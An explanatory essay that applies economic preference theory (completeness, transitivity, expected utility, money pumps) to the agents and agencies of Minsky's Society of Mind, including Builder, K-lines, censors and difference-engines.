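# Minsky's society of mind, and whether the parts of a mind can be modelled as agents with preferences

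## What does it mean to say that a part of a mind has preferences?

A person working late in the evening may feel hunger, sleepiness and ambition all at once, and each seems to want something different: a meal, a bed, or another hour of work. Can we treat each of them as a small economic agent, meaning something whose choices fit a consistent ranking of its options? The question belongs partly to the philosophy of mind and partly to the theory of choice, in which economists and philosophers study preference and decision. It arises especially from the society of mind, a theory that the American computer scientist Marvin Minsky set out in a 1986 book of that name.

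In the prologue to *The Society of Mind*, Minsky proposes to build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". He calls these parts agents. Each does a simple job that takes no thought, and intelligence comes from the way they join together. Minsky thinks the parts have to be mindless because explaining thinking in terms of smaller things that think would be circular. Yet he describes them in the language of desire. When someone picks up a cup of tea, he writes, "Your THIRST agents want you to drink the tea", while other agents want to keep hold of the cup or stop the tea from spilling.

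Saying that a part of a mind "wants" something could mean a great deal or almost nothing. Economists have a similar but exact concept, preference, which makes the question more precise.

### Three diners

In economics, the basic preference relation is "at least as good as", usually written ≽. A ≽ B means that the chooser considers option A at least as good as option B. If A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, the chooser strictly prefers A. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent. Economists also require the relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

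*Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) describes a person's preferences as the answers to a questionnaire with one question for each pair of options. The permitted answers are "I prefer x to y", "I prefer y to x" and "I regard x and y as equally desirable". Suppose three people fill it in for a lunch menu of curry, soup and salad, and that they may also leave a question blank, which the original questionnaire does not allow.

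| Question | Ana | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry or soup? | curry | curry | curry |
| Soup or salad? | soup | blank | soup |
| Curry or salad? | curry | blank | salad |

Ana ranks curry first, soup second and salad third. Ben's ranking is incomplete because he cannot compare salad with either of the other meals. This is different from being indifferent. If he were indifferent between salad and soup, and also between salad and curry, transitivity would make him indifferent between soup and curry, and he isn't. Carla's answers form a cycle.

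A utility function assigns a number u to every option so that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Ana's preferences can be represented by 3 for curry, 2 for soup and 1 for salad, or equally by 100, 2 and −17, since only the order matters. No numbers can represent Carla's preferences, because curry would need a higher number than soup, soup a higher number than salad, and salad a higher number than curry. Giving curry 3 and soup 2 respects Ben's single firm preference, but any number for salad would rank it above, below or level with each of the others, which adds judgements Ben never made.

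The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states that, for a finite list of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein prove the harder direction, that such preferences guarantee a utility function, by constructing one. They assign 1 to the lowest-ranked options, remove them, assign 2 to the lowest-ranked of those left, and continue until none remain. This procedure makes no reference to pleasure or satisfaction. The philosopher Daniel Hausman stresses in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that utility marks an option's place in a ranking and "is not something people seek or accumulate". Attributing a utility function to hunger therefore does not imply that hunger feels anything.

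Whole people often fail the consistency test. Osborne and Rubinstein report on a questionnaire that asks for 36 comparisons among nine holiday packages, each with a city, a hotel standard, a food rating and a price. Of about 1,300 responses by April 2018, only 15% contained no violation of transitivity. Nine packages make 84 sets of three, and the median respondent answered inconsistently on 6 of them. A quarter of respondents answered inconsistently on a set in which two of the three options were the same package with its features listed in a different order. The questionnaire is long and tiring by design, so the results are a poor guide to how often ordinary choices violate transitivity. Many of the consistent responses fitted a very simple rule, such as choosing by price alone. This suggests that a part of a mind that responds to one feature of the world could pass a consistency test that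 the whole person fails.

### What risk adds

Ana's ranking leaves out how much she prefers one meal to another. Soup might be nearly as good as curry for her, or barely better than salad. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and then John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got at this by adding gambles to the options. Offer Ana a choice between soup for certain and a lottery that yields curry with probability p and salad otherwise, and vary p until she is indifferent. If that happens at p = 3/4, soup lies three quarters of the way up the scale from salad to curry. Set u(salad) = 0 and u(curry) = 1, and then

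u(soup) = 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 = 3/4.

This calculation takes for granted that Ana values a lottery at its expected utility: the utility of each prize times its probability, summed over the prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences justify the assumption. They must be complete and transitive over lotteries, and they must meet two further conditions:

- Continuity: if C ≽ B ≽ A, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
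- Independence: if B ≽ A, then a lottery that gives B with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C and p may be.

By their theorem, preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function such that the chooser always ranks lotteries by expected utility. The chooser need not calculate anything. But the theorem requires a very large set of options, because any two lotteries in the set can be the prizes of a further lottery, which must also be in the set. It is much harder to imagine hunger having preferences among all of these than a person having them.

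Numbers that only rank options are called ordinal, and their averages are meaningless. For example, a fair coin toss between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, which is higher than the 2.5 average of a toss between options numbered 0 and 5. Renumbering the top option from 5 to 10 leaves the order unchanged, but the second toss now has the higher average, 5. The lottery method produces interval, or cardinal, utilities, which are all determined once someone has fixed the zero and the unit. If salad is 1 and curry is 5, soup has to be 4. Any two such scales for the same preferences are related by u′ = a·u + b, with a positive.

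Even interval utilities cannot be compared between choosers. Two people might rank every meal and every lottery the same way, though one loves curry and the other finds it only the least bad option. Likewise, even if hunger and sleepiness each had a full utility function, those functions would not determine whether a meal is worth more to hunger than a nap is to sleepiness.

Both of the extra conditions can be disputed. Continuity implies that a person would accept some chance of death for ten dollars. Many people deny this, although, as the encyclopedia entry points out, the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Independence conflicts with the choices many people make in an example that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s. One of 100 tickets is drawn, and many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500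 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. If the prize on tickets 35 to 100 is replaced with nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble, although both options changed in the same way. No utility function makes both choices maximise expected utility.

### The money pump

The usual argument against cycles like Carla's is that they cost money. Suppose she would pay at least 10 cents to swap any meal for one she prefers, and she starts with the salad.

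1. A trader offers her soup for the salad and 10 cents. She prefers soup, so she accepts.
2. He offers her curry for the soup and 10 cents. She accepts.
3. He offers her the salad back for the curry and 10 cents. She prefers salad to curry, so she accepts.

After three trades, each of which she considered an improvement, she has the salad she started with and is 30 cents poorer, and the trader can start again.

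The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) tells the same story about a stamp collector and draws out two assumptions on which it depends. One is that the options combine with some other good, here money. The other is that however many trades have gone before, each preferred swap remains worth some loss of that good. Carla has a purse, so both are plausible for her, at least for a while. Hunger has no purse. Unless a part of a mind holds something it can lose, and ranks having more of it above having less, nobody can pump it, and the argument gives no reason why its preferences should be transitive. (Philosophers disagree about whether gaps like Ben's expose a chooser to similar losses.)

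Some defences of transitivity don't rely on the trader. The philosopher John Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better" means. His opponents, Larry Temkin among them, reply that different features may count in different comparisons: speed when comparing cars A and B, safety for B and C, beauty for A and C. Any cycle can be removed by redescribing the options, a move Hausman warns against. If "salad when soup is the alternative" and "salad when curry is the alternative" count as two options, Carla has a consistent ranking of four. If any such redescription is allowed, transitivity rules out nothing. Hausman, following Broome, concludes that one needs a substantive view about which differences between options could rationally matter. A theorist can at least ask a person which differences matter to them, but has to decide which meals hunger distinguishes, and a careless theorist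 could make almost any behaviour look consistent.

### Summaries of choices, or causes of them

The axioms don't specify what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson suggested defining preference through choice. Revealed preference theory, which grew from this suggestion, can treat preferences as a summary of what someone chooses or would choose. In its simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a chooser who picks X from some menu that also contains Y. Completeness follows as long as the chooser has to choose. If Ben has to order one of two dishes, the one he orders counts as at least as good for him as the other.

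On this reading, preferences are not confined to people. Ross, in *The Economic Agent* (2012), defines an economic agent as "a reference point for ascription of a utility function", and notes that economic models have treated neurons, groups of neurons, households and the populations of whole countries as agents. He adds that if an agent simply is a utility function, then a change of tastes makes a new agent, which he considers an excellent reason not to equate economic agents with people. Hunger seems to qualify as an agent by this standard. But the order at the restaurant is the person's, so someone who wants to know hunger's ranking must find a way to tell which choices are hunger's. Otherwise, different ways of dividing up the person might fit the same orders equally well.

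Hausman defends the rival view that preferences are subjective states that combine with beliefs to cause choices. A diner may prefer curry but order soup because she wrongly thinks the curry has run out, so her order alone does not reveal her ranking. People also have preferences about things they will never choose between, such as tomorrow's weather. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists favour some version of this view. Hunger would then have to meet a much stricter standard to count as having preferences, since it would need comparative attitudes of its own and perhaps beliefs as well. This is a problem for Minsky, whose theory cannot use parts with states of mind because they would bring back the thinking he set out to explain.

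Functionalists take an intermediate position. They identify a preference by the role it plays in evaluating options and motivating action, and they count it as real if the best theory of the behaviour has to include it. On this view, a mindless part could have preferences if it did enough to fill that role.

### Goals and preferences

Minsky's examples usually show parts with goals. In *Emotional Exploitation*, a section of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, he recalls falling asleep over a technical problem when he found himself imagining that a rival, "Professor Challenger", was about to solve it. The flash of anger kept him awake. In his account, a resource called Work was serving one of his principal goals and could not directly switch off another called Sleep, but it had learned that a certain fantasy arouses Anger and that Anger disrupts Sleep. In *Emotion*, a section of the 1986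 book, he compares this to using a stick to get something out of reach.

A goal is an outcome that a system represents and keeps working towards until it gets there. It specifies one outcome, whereas a preference compares at least two. Suppose that Sleep has the goal of being asleep by eleven. This goal doesn't determine whether half past eleven is better than two in the morning, since both miss it. Ranking them requires a measure of how badly each outcome misses. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a ranking of this kind, in which every option has a distance d from an ideal option, and x ≽ y whenever d(x) ≤ d(y). The ranking is complete and transitive because distances are numbers. But a system can pursue its goal without containing any such measure. A preference doesn't require a goal either, since someone can prefer sun to rain and do nothing about it.

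In Minsky's story, Work finds an indirect route to a fixed end, which is good evidence that it has a goal. The story doesn't include the kind of comparison that would be evidence of a preference, such as Work giving way to Sleep when another page would mean losing a whole night's rest, but holding out when it would mean losing only ten minutes.

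## How does Minsky's society of mind work?

Minsky got the idea of parts like Work and Sleep largely from robotics. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert, his collaborator at the MIT Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, worked with their students for several years on a machine that could build with children's blocks. In *Easy Things Are Hard*, a section of the 1986 book, he writes that this experience, more than anything they had learned about psychology, led them to many of the theory's ideas.

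### A robot, an abandoned draft and a book

The robot had a mechanical hand with touch sensors in its fingertips, and a television camera for an eye. In *Examining the Society of Mind*, Singh (2003) describes its task as copying block structures that it saw through the camera. (Push Singh was a doctoral student at MIT who worked with Minsky, and he writes as an admirer.) The programs that looked for block edges often failed, so the team added programs that used touch to check what the camera had found. Other programs steered the hand around obstacles, made plans, or checked that each step of a plan had happened. Some problems were ones that adults never notice, such as the need to avoid taking the next block from the tower the robot was building.

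Minsky and Papert concluded that no single method would be enough, even for stacking blocks. This went against the usual view in artificial intelligence. Allen Newell, one of the founders of the field, had written in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality", wandering over its goals like an explorer over the countryside.

In the mid-1970s Minsky and Papert tried to write a book about their alternative. They had a substantial draft by 1976 but abandoned it because they thought the ideas were not mature enough. Singh, who read the unpublished draft, quotes a passage about "sub-persons" who hold conversations in the head, in which Minsky and Papert say that these participants really "exist". Papert then turned to theories of education. Minsky continued alone, publishing parts of the theory in a series of papers and then *The Society of Mind* in 1986, which the blog Banapana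 (2026) describes as 270 short chapters. He published a sequel, *The Emotion Machine*, in 2006, in which he usually calls the parts of the mind resources.

Minsky calls the mind a community of agents in the 1976 draft, but he had grown more careful about the social comparison by the 1986 book. In its *Glossary and Bibliography*, he reserves the word "community" for groups of people because he does not want to suggest that a mind resembles a human community "in any particular way". Yet in the same book he asks the reader to picture a child's mind as full of smaller minds. His writing therefore gives mixed support for treating the parts of a mind like consumers with preferences.

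### Builder from outside and from inside

In *The World of Blocks*, Minsky describes a child whose mind contains smaller minds, and introduces an agent called Builder that makes towers. The job is too big for one simple agent, so Builder calls on others. One of them, Add, puts one more block on the tower. To do that, Add switches on Find, Get and Put, which depend on agents such as Move and Grasp. Minsky explains in *Hierarchies* that the chain ends with small agents that move the arm, hand and finger joints. He compares Builder to an executive who is far removed from the people who make the product.

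To keep the parts mindless, Minsky requires the theorist to replace any agent that has to do something complicated with a group of agents that do simpler things. Otherwise the theory would be like the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that Edgar Allan Poe exposed as having a man inside.

Minsky thinks that whether Builder knows how to build depends on how one looks at it. To an observer who watched only its results, Builder would seem to know its job, and Minsky calls it an "agency" when it is viewed this way. An observer who looked inside would find a few switches that turn one another on and off, and no knowledge of towers anywhere. Minsky calls Builder an "agent" when it is viewed this way, and as an agent it cannot know anything. Similarly, a driver sees a steering wheel as a device for changing direction, while a mechanic sees it as one piece in a chain of shafts, gears and rods.

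The terms "agent" and "agency" are not used consistently. In a 1991 reply to reviewers, quoted by Singh, Minsky seems to reverse them, using "agent" for the single process as seen from outside and "agency" for the structure inside that produces the behaviour. Singh uses "agent" for a component simple enough to understand and "agency" for a group of them that does more than any one could, which is easier to apply. The point about viewpoints holds under either usage. If Builder's knowledge of towers is visible only from outside, a preference for tall towers might be too.

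### Memory, needs and prohibitions

A mind made of switches needs a way to remember which settings worked. Minsky's answer is the K-line, which he describes in *K-Lines* as a wirelike structure that attaches itself to whichever agents are active when someone solves a problem or has a good idea. Activating the K-line later arouses those agents again and puts the person into a state of mind much like the earlier one. Minsky's student Kenneth Haase compared this to smearing your hands with red paint before repairing a bicycle. Every tool you use ends up with a red mark, so you know which ones to pick up next time.

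On this account, a memory is a way of putting the mind into a particular state rather than a stored picture or sentence. Singh points out that a K-line can also record false starts and unexpected discoveries, which the finished solution leaves out. Repeating the earlier state exactly would not be much use, though, because the next bicycle and its fault will be different. *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of MIT Media Lab course slides, describes Minsky's remedy, in which the mind makes strong connections at one level of detail and weaker ones above and below it. The weak connections supply assumptions about what is usual, which new evidence can easily displace.

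Some parts of the mind are present from birth. Minsky calls them proto-specialists, an idea he took from the ethologist Niko Tinbergen's work on animal instinct. Each is a largely separate system, built by the genes, that provides a first solution to a problem such as finding food and water, keeping warm or escaping danger. Observers interpret their activity in an infant as different primitive emotions. Minsky proposes that cross-exclusion prevents several from acting at once. Each agent in a group inhibits all the others, so only one can stay active. As the child grows, the proto-specialists learn to use other agencies and one another, and the boundaries between them blur. Minsky thinks the accumulated networks of mutual use make adult emotions more complicated than those of infants.

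Other agents hold things back. A suppressor disrupts a state of mind that has already occurred, whereas a censor acts earlier and blocks the thoughts that would have led there. Take a child who keeps pulling blocks out from the bottom of her tower. A suppressor would stop her when she was already about to grab one. A censor would keep her from thinking of that block as available in the first place. Minsky says that suppressors are easier to build and need less memory, but are much less efficient. (This makes sense, since a censor has to recognise all the states of mind that tend to come before the mistake.)

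The word "censor" comes from Sigmund Freud, who held that jokes slip forbidden thoughts past a mental censorship. Minsky (1980), in *Jokes and the Logic of the Cognitive Unconscious*, notes that this theory explains nonsense jokes less well than other humour, and extends the idea from forbidden wishes to faulty reasoning. Someone who laughs at an absurd argument may be learning not to reason that way. In the 1986 glossary, Minsky suspects that agents of this kind make up most of human memory. He suggests that psychologists had hardly noticed them because it is hard to study what people do not think. That is a fair point, but it also means that his estimate rests on very little evidence.

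A censor guards against one type of mistake, but some failures, such as going round in circles, can happen in any kind of thinking. Minsky handles these by dividing the brain in two. The A-brain senses and acts on the outside world, while the B-brain senses and acts only on the A-brain. *B-Brains* suggests that B might make A stop and do something else if A seems to be repeating itself, inhibit A's activity if A seems confused, and make A remember what it did if B considers it good. B can do the first two without knowing what A is working on, just as a manager can see that a meeting is going nowhere without following the technical argument. The third is harder to explain because B needs some standard of what is good.

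### How a quarrel ends

Parts with different jobs will sometimes get in each other's way. In *Conflict*, Minsky gives the child a second agent, Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Suppose that the tower is now high enough for Wrecker to smash, but Builder is set to go on adding blocks. Minsky first considers a simple policy. If Wrecker had put Builder to work in order to have something to smash, the decision could be left to Wrecker. He thinks it more realistic that a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, activated both of them, and that this agent has rivals of its own. The conflict then moves upwards:

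1. While Builder and Wrecker obstruct each other, Play-with-Blocks gets weaker.
2. It becomes less able to suppress its rivals, Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals.
3. If the quarrel goes on, it also weakens Play, the agent above all three kinds of play.
4. Eat or Sleep, which compete with Play, may then take control, and the child leaves the tower and asks for a snack.

Under Minsky's principle of noncompromise, the longer a conflict persists among an agent's subordinates, the weaker the agent becomes among its own competitors, until other agents take over and dismiss the ones in conflict. This is the fuller of two definitions in his book, and Nygren reproduces it in *Glossary of Terms*. In the book's own glossary, Minsky writes only that it may be better to ignore two conflicting agencies and hand control to an independent one. In Singh's version, a manager instead treats the disagreement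 as a sign that the problem needs restating, and brings in a third agent from whose point of view the conflict disappears.

Singh's version needs a much more capable manager, because choosing a third agent that will see the problem more clearly requires some understanding of the problem, which a simple switch lacks. The version that Nygren copies needs only a connection through which a prolonged conflict weakens the agent above. But even this is hard to reconcile with Minsky's assumption, stated in the glossary, that every agent in the book is either completely aroused or completely quiet, because Play-with-Blocks has to weaken gradually. Perhaps Play-with-Blocks is really an agency, and it weakens as fewer of the agents inside it stay active. That would resolve the difficulty, but readers have to supply this explanation themselves.

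In Minsky's procedure, the outcome depends on how long the quarrel between Builder and Wrecker lasts, and Sleep may win, ending both the building and the wrecking. The procedure doesn't compare what each part would gain or look for an exchange, such as two more blocks and then the crash, as an economist might expect. Builder and Wrecker don't need to rank outcomes for this to work. If they did, both could easily end up with something they ranked below a compromise.

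### Managers that grow

Noncompromise also helps explain how children's reasoning improves. Minsky credits Papert with the hypothesis, which he calls Papert's principle, that some of the most crucial steps in mental growth come from new ways of managing existing skills, rather than from new skills alone.

Minsky illustrates this with an experiment by the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. If an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, thin one, a child of five will usually say that there is now more water, while a child of seven or eight will say that the amount is the same. Minsky supposes that the younger child already has most of the knowledge she needs. She has agents that respond to the water's height and width, and she can notice that nobody has added any, but she lacks an arrangement for choosing which of these to rely on. The older child has a new manager in charge of the height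 and width agents. The water in the tall glass is higher, which suggests more, but narrower, which suggests less. The two agents therefore conflict, their manager loses influence, and the child relies instead on the fact that nobody has added any water.

The new manager only groups two agents so that a disagreement between them silences both, and it has no knowledge of water. Minsky's rule about unintelligent parts requires this sort of explanation, in which a rather stupid procedure gives an intelligent answer.

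Minsky thinks that children also learn which goals to pursue, and that they do this differently from learning a skill. As Singh explains it, when a parent or someone else the child is attached to praises her, she seeks out more problems like the one she has just solved, and when that person censures her, she avoids them. Other people's approval therefore partly shapes the society's goals.

### Work, Anger and Sleep

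Minsky's story of Professor Challenger, an imagined rival who keeps him awake at his desk, combines several of these mechanisms. Minsky recalls in *Emotional Exploitation* that the real man was a close friend who worked in a totally different field and was not about to solve any problem Minsky was working on. But the two had recently argued, which made him a suitable person to be angry with. The name comes from a character in Arthur Conan Doyle's novel *The Lost World*.

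Work cannot control Sleep directly, and *Emotion* adds that it cannot control Anger directly either, so it has to use the fantasy. A brain might lack these direct connections because a part that could turn off sleep at any time might soon exhaust the body.

Minsky calls this relationship exploitation, which he defines as one agency making use of another's activity without understanding how it works. Work needs only a connection, strengthened by past success, between a certain fantasy and being able to carry on. It doesn't have to represent what anger is or how anger affects the heart rate, and it doesn't matter that the fantasy is false. In the glossary, Minsky coins the word "simulus" for an illusion that something is present, produced by a process that evokes roughly the state that the real thing would cause at the higher levels of the mind. The imagined Challenger seems to fit this description.

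The last step, from Anger to Sleep, could be a case of cross-exclusion. If the two inhibit each other, arousing Anger is enough to hold off Sleep. Sleep doesn't negotiate or get anything in return for waiting, so the story looks less like a trade than like one agent triggering a mechanism that suppresses another.

### Why the parts barely understand one another

In Minsky's view, agencies usually exploit one another because they have such difficulty understanding one another. Minsky (1977) had already asked, in *Plain Talk About Neurodevelopmental Epistemology*, how the simplicity of agents affects communication within a single mind. *In-Sight* makes the general claim that the brain's specialised agencies almost certainly use different forms of representation and share no common code.

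Minsky argues in *Internal Communication* that simpler agents are harder to translate between, because the fewer things an agent does, the less likely it is that anything another agent does will correspond to them. Suppose one agent registers only whether a surface is wet or dry, and another only whether a sound is getting louder. Neither has a state that could stand for any state of the other. A translator between English and Japanese has the reverse problem, because each word has many meanings. The translator can narrow these down until the two sides match, but narrowing doesn't help two agents that have nothing in common to begin with.

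Minsky doubts that the signals between small agents mean anything. When Add turns on Get, the signal only has to activate Get, and Get's connections determine what happens next. But then it is unclear how Thirst, his example in *Exploitation*, can direct other agents to a cup. Thirst may represent the fact that water is found in cups, but only Find and Get can locate a cup and reach for it. *Communication Among Agents* raises the same problem with an apple. Get is too specialised to interpret a request for an apple, which leaves open how it comes to pick up an apple rather than a fork.

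Singh collects several solutions from Minsky's writings, and in most of them nobody has to translate anything.

- An agent can activate a K-line. If Thirst arouses the K-line for cups, this could put the visual agencies into a state in which cups stand out, and Find would then pick out whatever stands out. Thirst needs no way to express the idea of a cup in terms that Find can use. The connection, left over from earlier successes, does that work.
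- Several agencies can hold linked descriptions of the same thing. One might represent a cup's position relative to the body and another its position in the room. A change in either description immediately changes the other, so each agency finds the information it needs without asking for it.
- Agents can share a bundle of wires that mean nothing to begin with. Each sender attaches its K-lines to a random selection of wires, and receivers gradually learn which patterns are useful to them.

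The bundle of wires sounds hopeless, but the arithmetic is on its side. Suppose there are 100 wires and each signal uses 5 of them. The number of possible signals is

100! / (5! × 95!) = 75,287,520,

and two signals chosen at random have no wire in common about 77% of the time. A fairly small bundle can therefore carry a great many signals with little danger of confusion. The idea of random connection came from the computer scientist Calvin Mooers.

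Larger agencies can do better than this. Singh describes a proposal by Minsky in which one agency rebuilds an idea step by step in its own representations and signals each step to another agency, which carries out corresponding steps in its own. The two must agree fairly well on what the signals stand for. Minsky accepts that there will still be misunderstandings, because he thinks thoughts themselves are ambiguous and minds have had to learn to cope with this.

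This makes bargaining between small parts difficult. To accept an offer, a part has to represent what it would get and what it would give up, and a wet-or-dry agent can represent neither. Singh notes that Minsky and Papert thought most messages were too complicated for agents to pass around "like currency". The mental marketplace that Minsky also considers would have to use a much cruder common quantity.

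### Criticism and replies

The evidence for this is thin. Minsky draws on Piaget's experiments, his own experience and what went wrong with the robot, but the book reports no experiment that tests the theory, and nobody had run it on a computer. In the glossary, Minsky partly blames older computers, which could not simulate enough agents quickly enough, but he admits that his theories "are not specified clearly enough".

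Singh, writing 17 years later, found that few people had tried to implement much of the society of mind. He thinks one reason is that Minsky wrote in fragments and at several levels at once, with the more mechanical details scattered through the text. People did build some pieces. Pattie Maes designed a planning system out of many simple connected agents, and Hearn wrote a small programming language with K-lines as a basic element. Researchers in case-based reasoning, a method that solves new problems by adapting old solutions, took from the K-line theory the idea of replaying a whole earlier search, including its failures. But Singh knew of no literal implementation of K-lines, let alone of the whole society. By then, Soar, an architecture that Newell and his colleagues designed around a small set of basic mechanisms, had gone through a series of working versions.

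The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published reviews of the book in 1991, along with Minsky's response to four of them. One reviewer, Michael Dyer, suggested several alternatives to Minsky's way of building frames, which are structures that represent a thing by attaching its properties to slots. Dyer wanted to build them from networks of simple connected units. His criticism was constructive, but if such different mechanisms could fill the same role in Minsky's theory, then Minsky had left a lot open.

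Minsky had answered the complaint about detail long before. In a passage of the 1977 paper that Singh quotes, he expects some colleagues to "cry out for more lower-level details". He replies that there are real questions about the overall organisation of a mind, and that a detailed theory misses the point if machines that use it cannot be made to think. This is a good reason not to fix the details too early, but a weaker defence of a theory that still lacks them, because nobody can test whether a machine built on the theory would think until somebody has specified the machine.

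Singh defends Minsky as probably ahead of his time. He argues that few researchers in the 1980s and 1990s could comfortably think about learning, language, perception and action together, and that the field had split into dozens of specialities. That may explain why so few people tried, but it doesn't help someone work out what the theory predicts in a particular case. In *The World of Blocks*, for instance, Minsky says that a real Builder would have to judge whether it had enough blocks, and whether they were strong and wide enough to support the others. He doesn't describe the agents that would make these judgements, so anyone who claims that Builder prefers one block to another has to invent them.

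## Do Minsky's agencies have goals, and do they have preferences?

Minsky never explained how Builder would compare one block with another, but he was much more definite about what Builder would need to have a goal. His definition of a goal comes from a 1950s computer program, and it is exact enough for us to work out what, if anything, a part with a goal ranks.

### Difference-engines

In *Difference-Engines*, a section of the 1986 book, Minsky complains that the word "goal" mixes a thousand meanings. What people usually notice about a goal-driven system, he thinks, is that it doesn't simply react to what it meets. It treats things as objects to exploit, avoid or ignore, as though it were concerned with something that doesn't exist yet. If an obstacle diverts it, it removes the obstacle, goes round it or turns it to some advantage. Minsky then describes a machine that gives this impression,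 which he calls a difference-engine. It has to meet three conditions:

1. It contains a description of a "desired" situation.
2. It has smaller agents that respond to various differences between the desired situation and the actual one.
3. Each of these agents acts in a way that tends to reduce the difference that aroused it.

Suppose the description is of a tower three blocks high, and one block is on the table. An agent that responds to missing blocks switches on and activates Add. Once the third block is in place, no difference remains between the tower and the description, so the agent switches off. The machine can do this without representing why anyone would want a tower.

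Minsky took these principles from the General Problem Solver, a program that Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon developed in 1957. *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (Newell and Simon, 1958) describes it. Minsky outlines a simplified version in *Intentions and Goals*, part of a draft of *The Emotion Machine*. At every step, the program lists the differences between its descriptions of the present and future situations. It picks the most serious difference and applies a technique designed for that type. If a step makes things worse, the program goes back and tries a different technique.

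*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* includes a trace of the program working on a logic proof. Near the end, it must turn "(P or Q) and R" into "(Q or P) and R". It finds that the two differ on the left, applies a rule to that side, and stops because the result is identical to the target. Earlier, it had rejected one subgoal as no easier than a previous one, so it was comparing tasks by difficulty as well as situations by their distance from the target.

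In the *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky defines a goal as the representation, in a difference-engine, of an imagined final state of affairs. He likes that this definition doesn't mention a person. Someone's agencies may have different goals without the person knowing. The definition also leaves out the joy of success and the frustration of failure, which Minsky attributes to interactions among the many agencies involved in pursuing a goal.

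### Does Builder want a tower?

If someone takes away Builder's blocks, it takes them back, and if someone knocks down its tower, it builds another. In *Intentions*, Minsky compares this to a ball rolling down a slope, which seems to try to get round whatever lies in its path. Builder overcomes harder obstacles than the ball does, but internally it just keeps finding blocks and putting them on top of other blocks. Minsky concludes that persistence isn't enough for a goal. He would agree that Builder wants a tower only after making sure that it contains something like an image or a description of one.

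This is a question about the machinery, and an experiment could help to answer it. Show Builder a three-block tower that someone else has just finished. If it holds a description of such a tower, it has nothing to do, whereas a Builder that merely stacks blocks will add a fourth. (A stacker with a rule for stopping at three would be a harder case, since the rule is already a very thin description.)

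Minsky thinks it is futile to ask whether difference-engines "really" want anything, because the distinction between really wanting something and only appearing to want it exists only in an observer's mind. As evidence, he cites the eighteenth-century physicist Jean Le Rond d'Alembert, who showed how to predict a rolling ball's behaviour perfectly by describing it as a difference-engine whose goal is to reduce its own energy. Minsky recommends using the word "goal" wherever it simplifies a description that would otherwise be unmanageable.

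Minsky's conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The physicist has a description of the bottom of the slope, but the ball contains none. By the test Minsky has just applied to Builder, the ball has no goal, even if talking as though it had one predicts its path well. Minsky can still say that we can choose whether to call Builder's condition "wanting". But a Builder with a description differs from a ball in its machinery, whether or not anyone observes it.

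Every point on the slope gives the ball a definite potential energy, so ranking the points from lowest to highest energy produces a complete and transitive order. The ball therefore has a ranking of a sort, even though it has no goal. If an economic agent is anything to which a theorist can ascribe a utility function, as Ross proposes, the ball seems to qualify.

In the later draft, Minsky replaces his two ingredients, persistence and a description, with three:

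- Aim: the system starts with a description of a possible future situation and can recognise some of the differences between that situation and the present one.
- Resourcefulness: it has some methods that may reduce differences of those kinds.
- Persistence: it keeps applying the methods.

The ball has only persistence. Minsky's example of something that has all three is the system that keeps an infant's temperature normal. When the baby is too hot it may sweat, pant or stretch out, and when it is too cold it curls up or shivers. For Minsky, whether such a system contains a description of a future situation is a matter of degree, and the description can be a rough sketch, a list of properties or just one property. A very simple part can therefore have a goal, but its description will leave out nearly everything that a ranking of options would have to cover.

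### What a difference-engine ranks

If the only differences that the tower-building difference-engine detects are missing blocks, we can describe each state by m, the number of blocks missing from a three-block tower. A finished tower has m = 0, two blocks have m = 1, one block has m = 2, and an empty table has m = 3. Ranking these states from fewest missing blocks to most gives a complete and transitive order, and 3 − m can serve as a utility function.

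Whether the machine uses this order depends on its design. A machine that meets only the three conditions of the 1986 book can respond to a missing block by adding one, without comparing a table that has one block with a table that has two. The General Problem Solver does make such comparisons. It goes back when a step makes things worse, which it can detect only by comparing the situations before and after the step.

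Such comparisons need extra machinery. In *A World of Differences*, Minsky points out that an object's height is already a difference between the locations of its top and bottom, so an agent called Taller, which compares two heights, has to react to a difference between differences. Similarly, if two blocks fall short of the description by one and one block falls short by two, a part that prefers the first state has to detect that its shortfall is smaller. It probably also needs some memory of whichever state is no longer present.

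Suppose the description is of a tower of three red blocks, and the machine registers two kinds of difference, missing blocks and blocks of the wrong colour. It could end up in any of three unfinished states. Each state gets a penalty of k for every missing block and 1 for every blue one, and a lower total is better.

| State | Blocks missing | Blue blocks | Penalty if k = 1 | Penalty if k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
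| Tall: three blocks, two of them blue | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Red: two blocks, both red | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mixed: two blocks, one of them blue | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Without a value for k, the description only establishes that Red is better than Mixed, since the two are equally high and Red has fewer blue blocks. Tall is better than both on height but worse on colour. This is the same pattern as Ben's at lunch, where he has one firm preference and a third option that he can't compare with either of the others. If k is 1, Red comes first and the other two tie. If k is 3, Tall comes first, then Red, then Mixed. So k is an exchange rate between height and colour, and its value can't be derived from the description of a red three-block tower.

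The problem can arise even with a single quantity, such as temperature. A baby may be a degree too hot or a degree too cold, and these are two kinds of difference because different responses deal with heat and cold. The goal of keeping a normal temperature doesn't determine which is worse.

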